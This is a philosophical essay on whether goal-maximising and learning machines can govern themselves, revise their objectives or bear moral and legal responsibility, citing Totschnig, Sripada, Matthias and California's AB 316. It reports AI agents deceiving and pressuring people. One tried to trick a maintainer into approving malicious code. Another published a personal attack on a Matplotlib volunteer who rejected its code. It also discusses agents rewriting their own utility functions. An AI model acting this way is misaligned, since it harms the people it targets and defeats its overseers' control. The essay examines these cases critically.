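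*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a paper from January 2026, takes a much more generous view, in which agentic systems already generate, rank and modify their own objectives in response to feedback. That is true of an agent that decides to look for a discount code and gives up when the code has expired. But the paper explains goals in terms of control loops that keep a system's predictions and results consistent, and a system can run such loops without ever assessing whether the goal is worth having. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a system can change a sub-goal that isn't working and still be unable to question the values behind it.

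| Machine | Works without intervention | Relies on its own learning | Nobody retains authority over its goals | Governs itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | no | no |
| Route planner | yes, once the owner has set it up | no | no | no |
| Game player | yes | yes, for its moves | disputable | no |
| Language-model agent | as far as its user allows | largely | no | no clear evidence |

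Self-government doesn't require operational autonomy. An agent that could question its own aims might still need permission for every purchase, much as a prisoner can still think for herself.

### Constraints and promises

Being constrained does not by itself prevent a machine from governing itself. *Ethical content in artificial intelligence systems* reports a common idea that autonomous agents decide freely, without external or ethical constraints, but Kant rejected this idea of freedom. He reasoned that a will is a kind of cause and that causes work according to laws, so a free will must have a law too, one that it gives itself. He concluded that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing. Even Ferreira's autonomous agents have constraints, which come from outside norms and their own commitments.

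People also bind themselves. Someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport at six has fewer options, and normally only the friend can release her. But she doesn't lose her autonomy, because making commitments is one way people run their lives. Similarly, the route planner wouldn't gain autonomy if its owner removed the limit on minutes near the school. The van would take A every morning instead of B, but the planner would choose it just as mechanically.

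How a constraint affects an agent's autonomy depends on where it comes from and whether the agent can assess it. Suppose a woman who overspends on holidays asks her bank to block any payment above 400 euros. When she tries to pay 450, the bank refuses, just as the payment service refuses the language-model agent. But the block is part of her own plan, and next month she can decide whether it was a good idea. If her employer had put the same block on a company card, it would have come from someone else, but she could still judge it for herself and accept it or argue against it. A phobia would be worse for her autonomy than either block, even though it comes from inside her, because what she thinks of it makes no difference to what she can do.

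The planner can't assess its limit. If the limit is a penalty, the planner weighs school minutes against speed, but somebody else chose the weights. The language-model agent, by contrast, can report that no flight to Lisbon costs less than 400 euros and ask whether the cap still makes sense. In doing so, it assesses the cap as a means to what the user wants. To assess the cap as the employee can, the agent would also have to be able to question whether the user's wishes should settle the matter.

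### Whether a maximiser can revise its objective

There is a well-known argument that a maximiser would never revise its own objective. Totschnig, who attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, calls it the *finality argument*:

1. A rational agent judges every action by its present final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.
2. Changing that goal makes it less likely that the agent will achieve it.
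3. So a rational agent will never change its final goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this holds. They imagine a chess-playing program that discovers an interface bug letting it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. A *realistic* agent predicts how it would behave after the change and judges that behaviour by its present utility function. An *ignorant* agent also uses its present function but doesn't account for how the change would alter its behaviour. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever function it will have then.

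The route planner illustrates the difference. Suppose it is choosing routes for the next ten mornings, a filter has removed A, and it could replace its objective with one that gives every route 10 points. If it did, all routes would tie, and we can assume it would take C.

| Design | Value of keeping the objective | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 70 | 30 | keep |
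| Ignorant | 70 | 70 | either |
| Hedonistic | 70 | 100 | replace |

If the planner keeps its objective, it takes B every morning for 7 points. If it changes its objective, it switches to C. The realistic design takes this switch into account and scores C by the present objective, at 3 points. The hedonistic design scores C by the new objective, at 10 points, while the ignorant design leaves the switch out of its calculation.

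Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, any policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. They acknowledge that the good performance of such agents is nearly tautological. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the proof assumes that the agent uses a model to evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function, that it can predict how changes to itself will affect its behaviour, and that the utility function doesn't itself favour such changes. The finality argument is therefore sound for this design but fails for others. The game player violates the first assumption because it has no model of its game, and the Q-learning that trained it violates the second.

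None of these failures is self-government. The hedonistic planner replaces its objective because the new one is easier to satisfy, and the ignorant planner might do so by accident.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the finality argument's idea of rationality. Being rational about means requires taking suitable means to the goals one has. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so hasn't failed to take a required means to any of its goals. Someone who gives up wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational when she stops practising. Their argument may well be right about what counts as irrational, but it matters less for predicting what a machine will do, because the realistic planner evaluates the replacement beforehand. Speed is still its objective at that point, and the replacement loses, 30 points to 70.

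The idea that agents protect their goals seems plausible to many people because a kind person would refuse a pill that made her cruel. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion of the paper of the same name, argues that someone who believes an outcome is wrong may have a moral reason not to acquire a goal that would lead her to bring it about. Defenders of the finality argument can't rely on that reason, because they make no assumptions about morality.

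Totschnig thinks it is a mistake to treat an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips converts the entire universe into them. Totschnig, following the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip once there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If the AI concluded that it doesn't, it would stop well before it had converted the universe. He thinks technical definitions don't remove the problem, because their terms belong to theories that could turn out to be wrong. The metre, for example, is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second. A chemist today would hardly know what to do with a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists thought burning things gave off.

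This shows that keeping the wording of a goal fixed doesn't determine what a machine will do. It is less clear that reinterpreting a goal is, for all practical purposes, a form of autonomy, as Totschnig holds. A courier with a parcel for "the red house" might find that the owners have painted it blue. When she works out where to go, she is finding out what her employer meant, not choosing an aim.

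Totschnig makes a stronger claim about a general AI, one that understands the world as broadly as people do. He says it would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals it considered valid. This depends on whether understanding a reason is enough to be moved by it. A con man can understand why it is wrong to cheat pensioners and still cheat them. Similarly, a maximiser could contain an accurate account of why its objective is worthless and use it only to predict how people will try to stop it. In an earlier paper, Totschnig argued that a general AI would change its original goal under any of four theories of where values come from. But in a design like the route planner's, discovering better values would not affect the system's choices unless someone had built in a connection.

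Totschnig accepts that the machines of 2020 had fixed goals, and he attributes this to their narrow understanding. A self-driving car, for example, can't learn anything that would make driving seem pointless. Language models are a better test of his claim, because their training texts contain arguments for and against almost every aim people have. But developers also train these models to keep to certain aims, so if a model never revises them, that may only show that the training worked.

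*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, distinguishes the fixed measurable quantity that AI researchers often treat as a system's goal from goals in a more abstract sense. If the quantity is broad enough, a machine could change many of its goals without changing its utility function. Russell has proposed machines of roughly this kind, which try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it. Wright and Sparks welcome this as a step towards machines that reason about ends, but they want a machine to judge for itself whether what people want is good. Russell's machine has no reason to revise its aim of serving people's wishes, only its estimate of what those wishes are.

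### A standard that learning cannot change

A similar point about learning leads to a conclusion about responsibility. The philosopher Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk from 2026, argues as follows:

1. A reinforcement learner needs a reward function before it can learn anything. A designer or biology has to supply it, and it determines what the learner seeks for its own sake.
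2. Learning changes the learner's estimates and policy so that it earns more reward. It can't change the reward function, because that is the standard by which a change counts as an improvement.
3. A learner that acts *knowingly*, with accurate estimates, and *competently*, without mistakes, can therefore choose only what the reward function favours.
4. If the reward function favours bad actions, the learner can't knowingly and competently do good ones instead, and it can't learn to favour them.
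5. So it is not morally responsible for its bad actions.

In his example, cheese brings a reward of 10 and grapes bring nothing. The learner may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which actions lead to cheese. Once it knows and makes no mistakes, it always goes for the cheese.

Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument against moral responsibility assumes determinism. If the distant past and the laws of nature together fix what we do, and we control neither, then we aren't responsible for what we do. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument is that we are responsible for acting on our desires only if we are responsible for having them, which leads to a regress. Sripada wants a more concrete argument that relies on neither determinism nor the regress.

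He considers several ways around this problem. Making the learner's world larger doesn't help, because a learner that plans and deliberates in a vast world still does so for the same reward. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because a program that follows its learned policy only some of the time is harder to predict but no better able to do good knowingly.

A designer could add a higher-order reward function that selects among ordinary ones, so that the learner could switch from preferring cheese to preferring grapes. But someone has to supply the higher-order function too, and it limits which switches the learner can knowingly and competently make. The finality argument relies on the same idea, that no goal ranks above the final one. Similarly, adding layers of scoring rules to the route planner left it a wanton in Frankfurt's sense.

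Perhaps a learner could be rewarded for doing whatever morality requires, without being given a list of right actions. It might start with the principle of deceiving others whenever that benefits it, ask whether it could will that principle as a universal law, and reject it. Sripada replies that another learner might start with a reward for doing whatever serves its selfish interests. It could reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, but the conclusion would not affect its behaviour.

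The last suggestion compares rewards with the starting beliefs of someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. Suppose two people know that a coin lands heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time. One is initially 10 per cent confident that it favours heads, and the other is 90 per cent confident. After six more heads than tails, they are about 98.8 and 99.98 per cent confident, so their starting beliefs hardly matter. Learners with different rewards might likewise converge on the right aims, given enough experience.

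Sripada answers that this compares the wrong things. Beliefs correspond to the learner's estimates and policy, which experience does change. The reward function corresponds to the standard that makes one belief better than another. One such standard is the *Brier score*, which measures accuracy by the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Neither person gains a reason to stop valuing accuracy, however many times the coin lands heads.

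### Competence, training and people

Much depends on what "competently" means in this argument. If a mistake is any choice that earns less reward than another, then a learner that knows where the cheese is can't competently choose grapes, but this follows from the definition and doesn't show that the learner lacks an ability. In the ordinary sense, competence is skill, and a learner can be skilful at something its reward doesn't favour. The CoinRun player, for example, got past the obstacles skilfully on its way past the coin. Sripada could reply that the player wasn't acting knowingly, since its estimates were wrong once the researchers had moved the coin. He could add that his point is about motivation, because nothing in a learner that values only cheese could make it prefer grapes because they are better.

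His own account of human rewards makes that claim less secure. He allows that people aren't born with rewards for particular things. Someone who enjoys displays of athletic skill and the company of his father and friends may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and the team itself then becomes a source of reward. Only the innate basis for such attachments is fixed. But if that basis is as broad as companionship, one person could become attached to a football team and another to a criminal gang. The gang member might later come to care about something better in the same way, with no change in his innate basis. The argument therefore holds only for someone whose innate basis allows no good attachments, and there can't be many people like that.

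The step from "cannot knowingly and competently do good" to "is not responsible" is also open to doubt. Sripada presents it as an intuition about an agent with a bad reward function, then concludes that no reinforcement learner is truly responsible for anything. But a learner with a good reward function can knowingly and competently do good. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a person may deserve praise for doing right even if she couldn't have done otherwise because she saw so clearly what she ought to do. If Wolf is right, Sripada's argument shows at most that learners with bad reward functions aren't to blame for what they do.

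Even that is disputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that judging a person responsible roughly means attributing certain powers to her and seeing her behaviour as arising in the right way from her use of them. Philosophers disagree about which powers these are. Some look for a general ability to recognise and respond to reasons, and a thief who cares only about money may have that ability without using it.

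A more basic problem is that Sripada calls the reward function the agent's "North Star", but for trained machines such as the game player and the language-model agent, the reward was a training signal. The finished system need not contain that signal or even aim at what it favoured, as the CoinRun player showed. We therefore can't infer from the reward what the system is able to do.

One could restate the argument with the trained network in place of the reward function. The network determines the system's choices, the system didn't choose the network, and it can't revise the network after training stops. But the argument then becomes that the system isn't responsible for its actions because it isn't responsible for their source. This is very close to Strawson's argument, which Sripada wanted to avoid. Sripada's version fits best where rewards continue throughout an agent's life, as they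 may in human brains.

Sripada thinks it plausible that people are reinforcement learners, and he cites models that treat economic choices, bodily movements and deliberation as reinforcement learning. He calls this an open empirical question and accepts that if people are reinforcement learners, they aren't truly responsible for what they do either. Some readers will be more confident that a man who poisons his business partner is to blame than they are of any premise about knowing and competent choice. If he turns out to be a reinforcement learner, they will conclude that reinforcement learners can be to blame. Sripada could fairly answer that sceptics about responsibility have always met this response, and that our confidence in blaming people may be no more than habit.

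Neither side can use the argument to show that people are responsible and learning machines are not, unless people turn out to learn in some other way. Distinguishing the courier from the route planner on this point requires a different reason. The obvious candidate is that the courier cares about several things that can conflict, while the route planner has only a single score. She may put fairness above loyalty to her employer, or her friendships above her ambition, and after enough such conflicts she may want a different kind of life.

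## Who is responsible for what a maximiser does

Suppose the courier scrapes a parked car and drives on without leaving a note. Most people would blame her. If a driverless van on the planner's route did the same, people would still ask who was responsible, but they could mean several things by it.

Something *causes* a harm if it is an important part of how the harm came about, as a storm can be. Someone is *answerable* for a harm if others may fairly demand an explanation from them, *deserves blame* if they are a fitting target for resentment or punishment, and *owes compensation* if they have a duty to pay for the damage. A three-year-old who scratches a car with a key causes the damage but doesn't deserve blame. Her parents may have to explain and pay, even if they were watching her as carefully as anyone could. A surgeon whose patient dies after a faultless operation owes the family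 an explanation but no money. So even if we know that the van's software caused the scrape, we don't yet know who should explain it, take the blame or pay.

### Control and knowledge

People are usually to blame for what they did only if they controlled it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but his ignorance may excuse him. It would be a poor excuse if he had ignored a warning sign next to the switch.

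Control is harder to define. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish the power to do something else from *guidance control*, steering one's own behaviour whether or not an alternative was open. They think blame requires only guidance control, because of a case Harry Frankfurt invented. Jones is considering an act, and Black is ready to make him do it if he shows signs of backing out. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible for it. Critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could at least have shown signs of backing out. If the case works, though, a limit on someone's options doesn't by itself remove responsibility. Similarly, an employee who never tries to overspend is honest even if her company card would have refused the payment.

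Guidance control requires that the process behind the action respond to reasons in an intelligible pattern. Fischer and Ravizza describe someone too erratic to meet this requirement, who would skip a basketball game if the ticket cost 1,000 dollars but not if it cost 2,000. The process must also register some moral reasons and belong to the agent. The route planner is more consistent than most people, since it avoids route A at a penalty of 2 and at every higher penalty. But it registers no moral reasons, only numbers that somebody may have chosen for moral reasons. The language-model agent can write about moral reasons, though those reasons may not control what it does.

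Philosophers also distinguish an *excuse* from an *exemption*. The man at the switch has an excuse for one act, but we could still blame him for others. A toddler is exempt because we can't reasonably demand better of her. The debate about whether machines can be to blame is mostly about exemption, while the debate about their makers and owners is mostly about excuses.

### Whether blame requires consciousness

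Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues that machines are not morally responsible for what they do unless they are conscious. A moral agent, someone accountable under moral standards, needs two capacities. One is free choice, which a person lacks if somebody has injected her with a drug that makes her uncontrollably angry. The other is knowing right from wrong, which involves understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it is reasonable to believe that both capacities require consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

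Semler (2025) makes the best objection in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, which asks whether each capacity needs felt experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand why being one matters morally. Semler then imagines a being that works just like a human but feels nothing. It has harmed someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible.

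The philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that competent moral agents need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. People can extend their own experience of pain to pains they have never had, but a being that has never felt anything would have nothing to extend. Semler concedes that the people in these examples are conscious and that no being today has moral understanding without consciousness, but asks why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough without having felt it.

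Himma's point about punishment is harder to answer, at least if punishment is meant to make the offender suffer. But it shows only that punishing an unconscious wrongdoer would be pointless, and we can blame people we can't punish, such as the dead. Semler also concedes that the argument is harder to defend under theories that base responsibility on emotions. Even if Semler is right, this would only mean that a lack of consciousness doesn't exempt the language-model agent from responsibility. The agent would still need moral understanding, and fluent writing about morality is weak evidence of that.

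### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders try to avoid the question of machine minds by separating moral agency from responsibility. They hold that a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility, only the ability to do good or evil. An observer judges the agent by choosing measurable features of its behaviour and setting a threshold on them. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They call such a machine accountable because it is the source of the harm. People can respond by modifying, isolating or deleting it, without claiming that it deserved this.

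Suppose the van's threshold is two minutes past the school on any morning. The planner that mixes routes A and B then counts as evil, and the one that filters each trip counts as good. But the owner created this difference by choosing between an average and a rule for every trip, so it would be odd for a parent to blame the planner.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, and several co-authors have made a similar objection. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* takes an example from her work in which a traffic light and an officer directing traffic perform the same function but are not morally the same. We can ask the officer why she waved a lorry into the junction, and she may realise that she was wrong. Calling the light accountable seems to add little to saying that it caused a crash and needs repair. Floridi and Sanders can answer that their vocabulary lets people identify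 and correct a harmful system before finding anyone at fault. That is useful, but "accountable" normally describes someone who can give an account, and their definition doesn't require this.

### A history of design

In "Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents" (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would not be responsible, because of its history. They use the American philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. In one of his examples, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value hard work. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Both women now work equally hard for the same reasons. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous in working so hard, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to examine and shape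 her own values. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that designing and programming a robot undermines its autonomy in a similar way.

But the brainwashers overrode values Beth already had, and a new robot has none. Children also acquire their first values before they can examine them, and if that were enough to exempt someone from responsibility, nobody would ever be responsible. A defender can reply that parents only influence a child's values, while designers fix a robot's and may do so with particular acts in mind. This is true of the route planner but less so of trained systems, which can acquire goals that nobody chose. Yet it would be strange if a robot became a better candidate for blame because its designers had failed to give it the values they wanted.

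Perhaps the history matters because it affects what the agent can do now. Mele's examples involve values that the victim can't realistically shed. If Beth could reflect on her new devotion to work and drop it, we would be readier to hold her responsible for keeping it. The same test would apply to the robot, but it concerns present abilities, which an agent could have whatever its past. Sripada's argument about reward functions doesn't help here, because it may exempt people from responsibility too.

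### Resentment and training

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson began his account of responsibility with how people treat one another. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he noted how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but resentment is appropriate only if he acted out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude and similar *reactive attitudes* express a demand for regard. We suspend them towards people who can't take part in ordinary relationships, and take an *objective attitude* instead. We then see the person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", which closely describes how developers treat language models.

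According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers read Strawson as holding that no further fact about people justifies these practices. On that reading, if we came to resent language-model agents, demand apologies from them and forgive them, they would be responsible. But a whole community can blame the wrong things. Courts in medieval Europe tried and executed pigs for killing children, and few people now think the pigs deserved it. R. Jay Wallace, who defends a version of Strawson's view, agrees that responsibility depends on our practices but thinks they commit us to fairness. It would presumably be unfair to blame a machine for ignoring a demand it can't understand. If so, getting angry with a machine doesn't make it responsible, and we have to look at its abilities again.

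Some philosophers justify praise and blame by their effects. For Moritz Schlick, asking who was responsible meant asking whose motives punishment or reward could usefully change. On this view, a machine that learns from reward looks like an ideal candidate for responsibility. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also think this kind of learning matters, but for a different reason. They distinguish abilities like playing chess, which a person learns by trying, getting feedback and adjusting, from properties like a glass's fragility, which require no practice. They argue that reinforcement learners, unlike programs built from logical rules, can have abilities learned in this way, but that these abilities differ enough from human ones to raise doubts about what kind of agents such systems are.

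But learning from feedback doesn't show that a machine deserves blame. Wallace objects that we blame a particular person for what she has done, whereas incentives are justified wherever they work. If a developer lowers the reward for reckless driving in a simulator, the machine may drive better, even though it hasn't yet hurt anybody. The developer has reason to keep training the machine but no reason to resent it.

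### The responsibility gap

If the machine is exempt, its makers or users might seem to be responsible by default. Andreas Matthias denied this in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and this requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned from experience.
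3. So they don't have enough control to be responsible for what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias supported the second premise by comparing kinds of software. A programmer can reread explicit rules and correct a bad one, but nobody can read a trained neural network this way. A system that keeps learning while in use must also try actions whose results it can't yet estimate, so some of its errors are part of its normal operation. He thought society would have to either do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't close.

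Robert Sparrow gave a sharper version of the problem in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. The aircraft acts for reasons of its own, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners, and has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for a threat.

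Sparrow considered three parties who might be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and a system that really makes its own choices will do things they neither intended nor could predict. The commanding officer ordered the mission but not the massacre, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less her orders determine whom it attacks. The aircraft can't suffer, so we can't punish it, and Sparrow thought that only something we can punish can be responsible. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. He compared them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do.

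### Controlling a risk

Matthias's first premise sets a stricter condition for responsibility than we normally apply to people. The owner of a dog that has bitten two visitors can't predict whom it will bite next, but she can keep it on a lead. If she lets it loose in a playground and it bites a child, she can't excuse herself by saying that the dog chose the child, because she controlled the risk and knew what kind of harm to expect. Similarly, a company that can't predict its machine's next action can still test it, restrict its tools, monitor it, or decide not to sell it.

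What people should have known also changes with experience. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a report from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about a cyber-security test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Fourie adds that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to a particular company or developer. That doesn't establish a gap in responsibility, since people may be at fault long before anyone identifies them. Laboratories that run such tests now have far less excuse for being surprised than a laboratory had in 2004.

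This reply works less well for Sparrow's aircraft. An officer who uses a weapon with a small known risk of attacking prisoners may be reckless, but that is a different wrong from deliberately bombing them. The blame she deserves seems too small for what happened. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves any blame.

Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility depends on how we think of the aircraft. If a landslide had killed the soldiers, nobody would look for a murderer. Someone who sees the aircraft as a complicated mechanism can treat the deaths in the same way, apart from any carelessness by the people who sent it. Someone who believes the aircraft killed the soldiers for a reason will find this unsatisfying, because a deliberate killing seems to require a killer who is to blame. So the gap looks largest to people who think the machine has a good deal of agency but still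 don't hold it to blame.

Johnson rejects an earlier step in the argument. As Tollon explains, she holds that a computer system's behaviour depends on the intentions of its designer and its user, so responsibility stays with them. This fits a search engine quite well. But nobody intended the CoinRun player to run past the coin, so its designers' intentions don't explain that behaviour. The designers of a real vehicle could still be responsible for such behaviour on the same grounds as the dog's owner, who never intended a bite.

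### Taking responsibility and paying

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Someone would then have to answer for it, and people might be more careful, since few generals would accept responsibility for a machine they didn't trust. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. If a friend takes the blame for a burglary I committed, he may go to prison in my place even though he is innocent. A general who accepts responsibility for the weapon takes on duties to explain, to apologise and perhaps to resign. She deserves blame only if she approved a weapon she should have refused.

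It is easier to decide who must pay for a harm than who is to blame for it. Under *strict liability*, someone must pay for a harm whether or not she was at fault. Many legal systems treat the makers of defective products this way, partly because a company can spread the cost through its prices and insurance. A legislature could do the same for driverless vans without waiting for philosophers to agree about Matthias's argument.

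Compensating victims doesn't remove the desire to punish, though. Tollon describes a *retribution gap*, in which a machine has caused serious harm and people strongly want to punish somebody, but no human is an appropriate target. They may then punish whoever is nearest, such as the technician who switched the machine on.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In 2026 the owner of an AI agent used its autonomy as an excuse. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the graph-drawing library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an agent created with the OpenClaw platform. The agent then researched him and published a personal attack on its blog, which portrayed a routine technical review as prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously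 and told him that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

The agent caused the harm, and the post looks like a means of getting the code accepted. Under the formal definitions of intention, we could test this by checking whether the agent still published such posts after maintainers had accepted its code. The agent could also use moral concepts, since it accused someone of prejudice. But it used them to pressure a stranger, which doesn't suggest that it understood why that was wrong. So the case for blaming the agent is weak on most of the accounts above, even if blame doesn't require consciousness.

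If the owner's message is true, the owner never asked for the attack and so did not act maliciously, but may still have been careless. The owner chose to run an agent that could publish with "little oversight", so the lack of oversight is no excuse. Nobody could have predicted the exact post, but anyone who sets an agent to get code accepted and lets it write in public can expect some of its writing to concern the people who reject the code. Approving each post before publication would have been an easy precaution. How much blame the owner deserves also depends on facts that the message leaves out, such as the agent's instructions and past behaviour. The anonymous owner has an obvious interest in saying that the bot acted alone.

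Others also controlled part of the risk. Truthdig reports that OpenClaw gives agents broad permissions and that many of its users don't understand the security implications. If the owner didn't realise what the agent could do, some of the responsibility may move to the people who made it so easy to run one.

Shambaugh's immediate difficulty was more practical than the one Matthias described. Someone was to blame, at least for carelessness, but Shambaugh couldn't hold them to account because he didn't know who they were. In the Truthdig essay, a bioethicist proposes that every agent have a publicly named "human-of-record", who authorises what it may do, remains answerable for it, and can switch it off. He worries that granting AI systems personhood would lead to "responsibility laundering", in which people blame their agents for what they themselves set in motion. Naming owners would remove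 the anonymity, but a named owner would not always deserve blame, since an agent could do harm even after its owner had taken every sensible precaution.

### Autonomy as a defence in court

A California law, AB 316, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, when sued for damage, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It was signed on 13 October 2025 and, under California's usual timetable, took effect on 1 January 2026.

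The law is narrower than it may sound. As an article on the legal site Mondaq points out, it does not introduce strict liability, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If Shambaugh sued the agent's owner in California, the owner couldn't simply plead that the bot had acted on its own, but could argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen the attack. Matthias's argument that autonomy matters rests on the same lack of foreseeability, so defendants can still raise his point in each case, even though they can't use autonomy as a complete defence.

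A tribunal in British Columbia had already rejected a similar argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind American courts, and it concerned a simple false statement, but it shows that a court can hold a company liable without deciding what kind of thing its chatbot is.

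Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, want to extend this approach to intent. Some legal claims require that somebody acted intentionally, but when an autonomous agent acts, nobody may have intended the particular act. In a 2026 white paper, Gervais and Nay argue that courts can find intent without examining a mind, because they already infer people's intent from conduct and attribute intent to companies. Courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, then assign that conduct to a developer, a user or another person. The AI would be "the means of attribution, not its target", and would not become a legal person.

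They propose five factors for deciding when to do this, which Mondaq summarises:

- *Autonomy and initiative:* how far the system went beyond what a human directed.
- *Goal persistence:* whether it kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles.
- *Inducement of reliance:* whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional attachment.
- *Opacity:* whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
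- *Deployment context:* whether it operates in a risky setting or deals with vulnerable people.

On the facts reported, the agent that attacked Shambaugh scores highly on the first two factors, because it turned to a new method after he had rejected its code. The other three seem to be better reasons for making somebody pay than for calling the conduct intentional. A program doesn't become more goal-directed because nobody can explain it, or acquire an intention because it is used in a hospital. Gervais and Nay could accept this, since they define legal intent by its function in law. But "intentional" then no longer means what it means when we blame a person, so a court using their test should not conclude from it that anyone acted with malice. For now, the five factors are a proposal and not part of any recognised legal test.

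Fourie also separates legal questions from moral ones. A *legal person* can hold rights and duties, while a *legal agent* can create, change or end them by acting. A newborn is a legal person but can't sign a contract. Moral agency depends on the agent's inner motives, but the law can give an act legal effect without settling what those motives are. Companies, for example, already have legal agency. So the law could give an AI system some legal agency without claiming that it understands right and wrong. Fourie thinks this may be worth considering when the system's behaviour can't adequately be traced to a human decision, in addition to holding its developers and owners responsible.

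The proposal needs an account of what the system could lose. A company that breaks a contract has money to pay damages and managers who want to avoid paying again. A flight-booking agent with no property would have a duty to pay compensation but no means to pay it, unless the law required its owner to fund or insure it. In that case the owner might as well owe the money directly. Fourie acknowledges that working out how to hold such agents to account is a further, probably more complex step. According to the Truthdig essay, some American states are writing laws to prohibit AI personhood.

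### Whom people actually blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense when they decide who caused something, so it matters how people make that judgement about AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American adults. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at an invented bank, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

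In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses. The second experiment had about 160 participants in three groups and varied how much the AI decided. The third had another 160 people in two groups and swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

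| What happened | Cause: AI / human | Effect size | Blame: AI / human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the bank | 62 / 82 | 0.52 | 47 / 87 | 0.96 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 80 / 51 | 0.69 | 74 / 50 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 / 48 | 0.58 | 73 / 49 | 0.44 |
| AI orders a person to hack the bank | 57 / 83 | 0.67 | 57 / 87 | 0.73 |
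| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 25 / 92 | about 1.8 | 25 / 94 | 1.80 |

The effect size is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. (For the causal ratings in the last row, the paper prints 0.28, which doesn't fit its own test statistic. That statistic implies about 1.8.)

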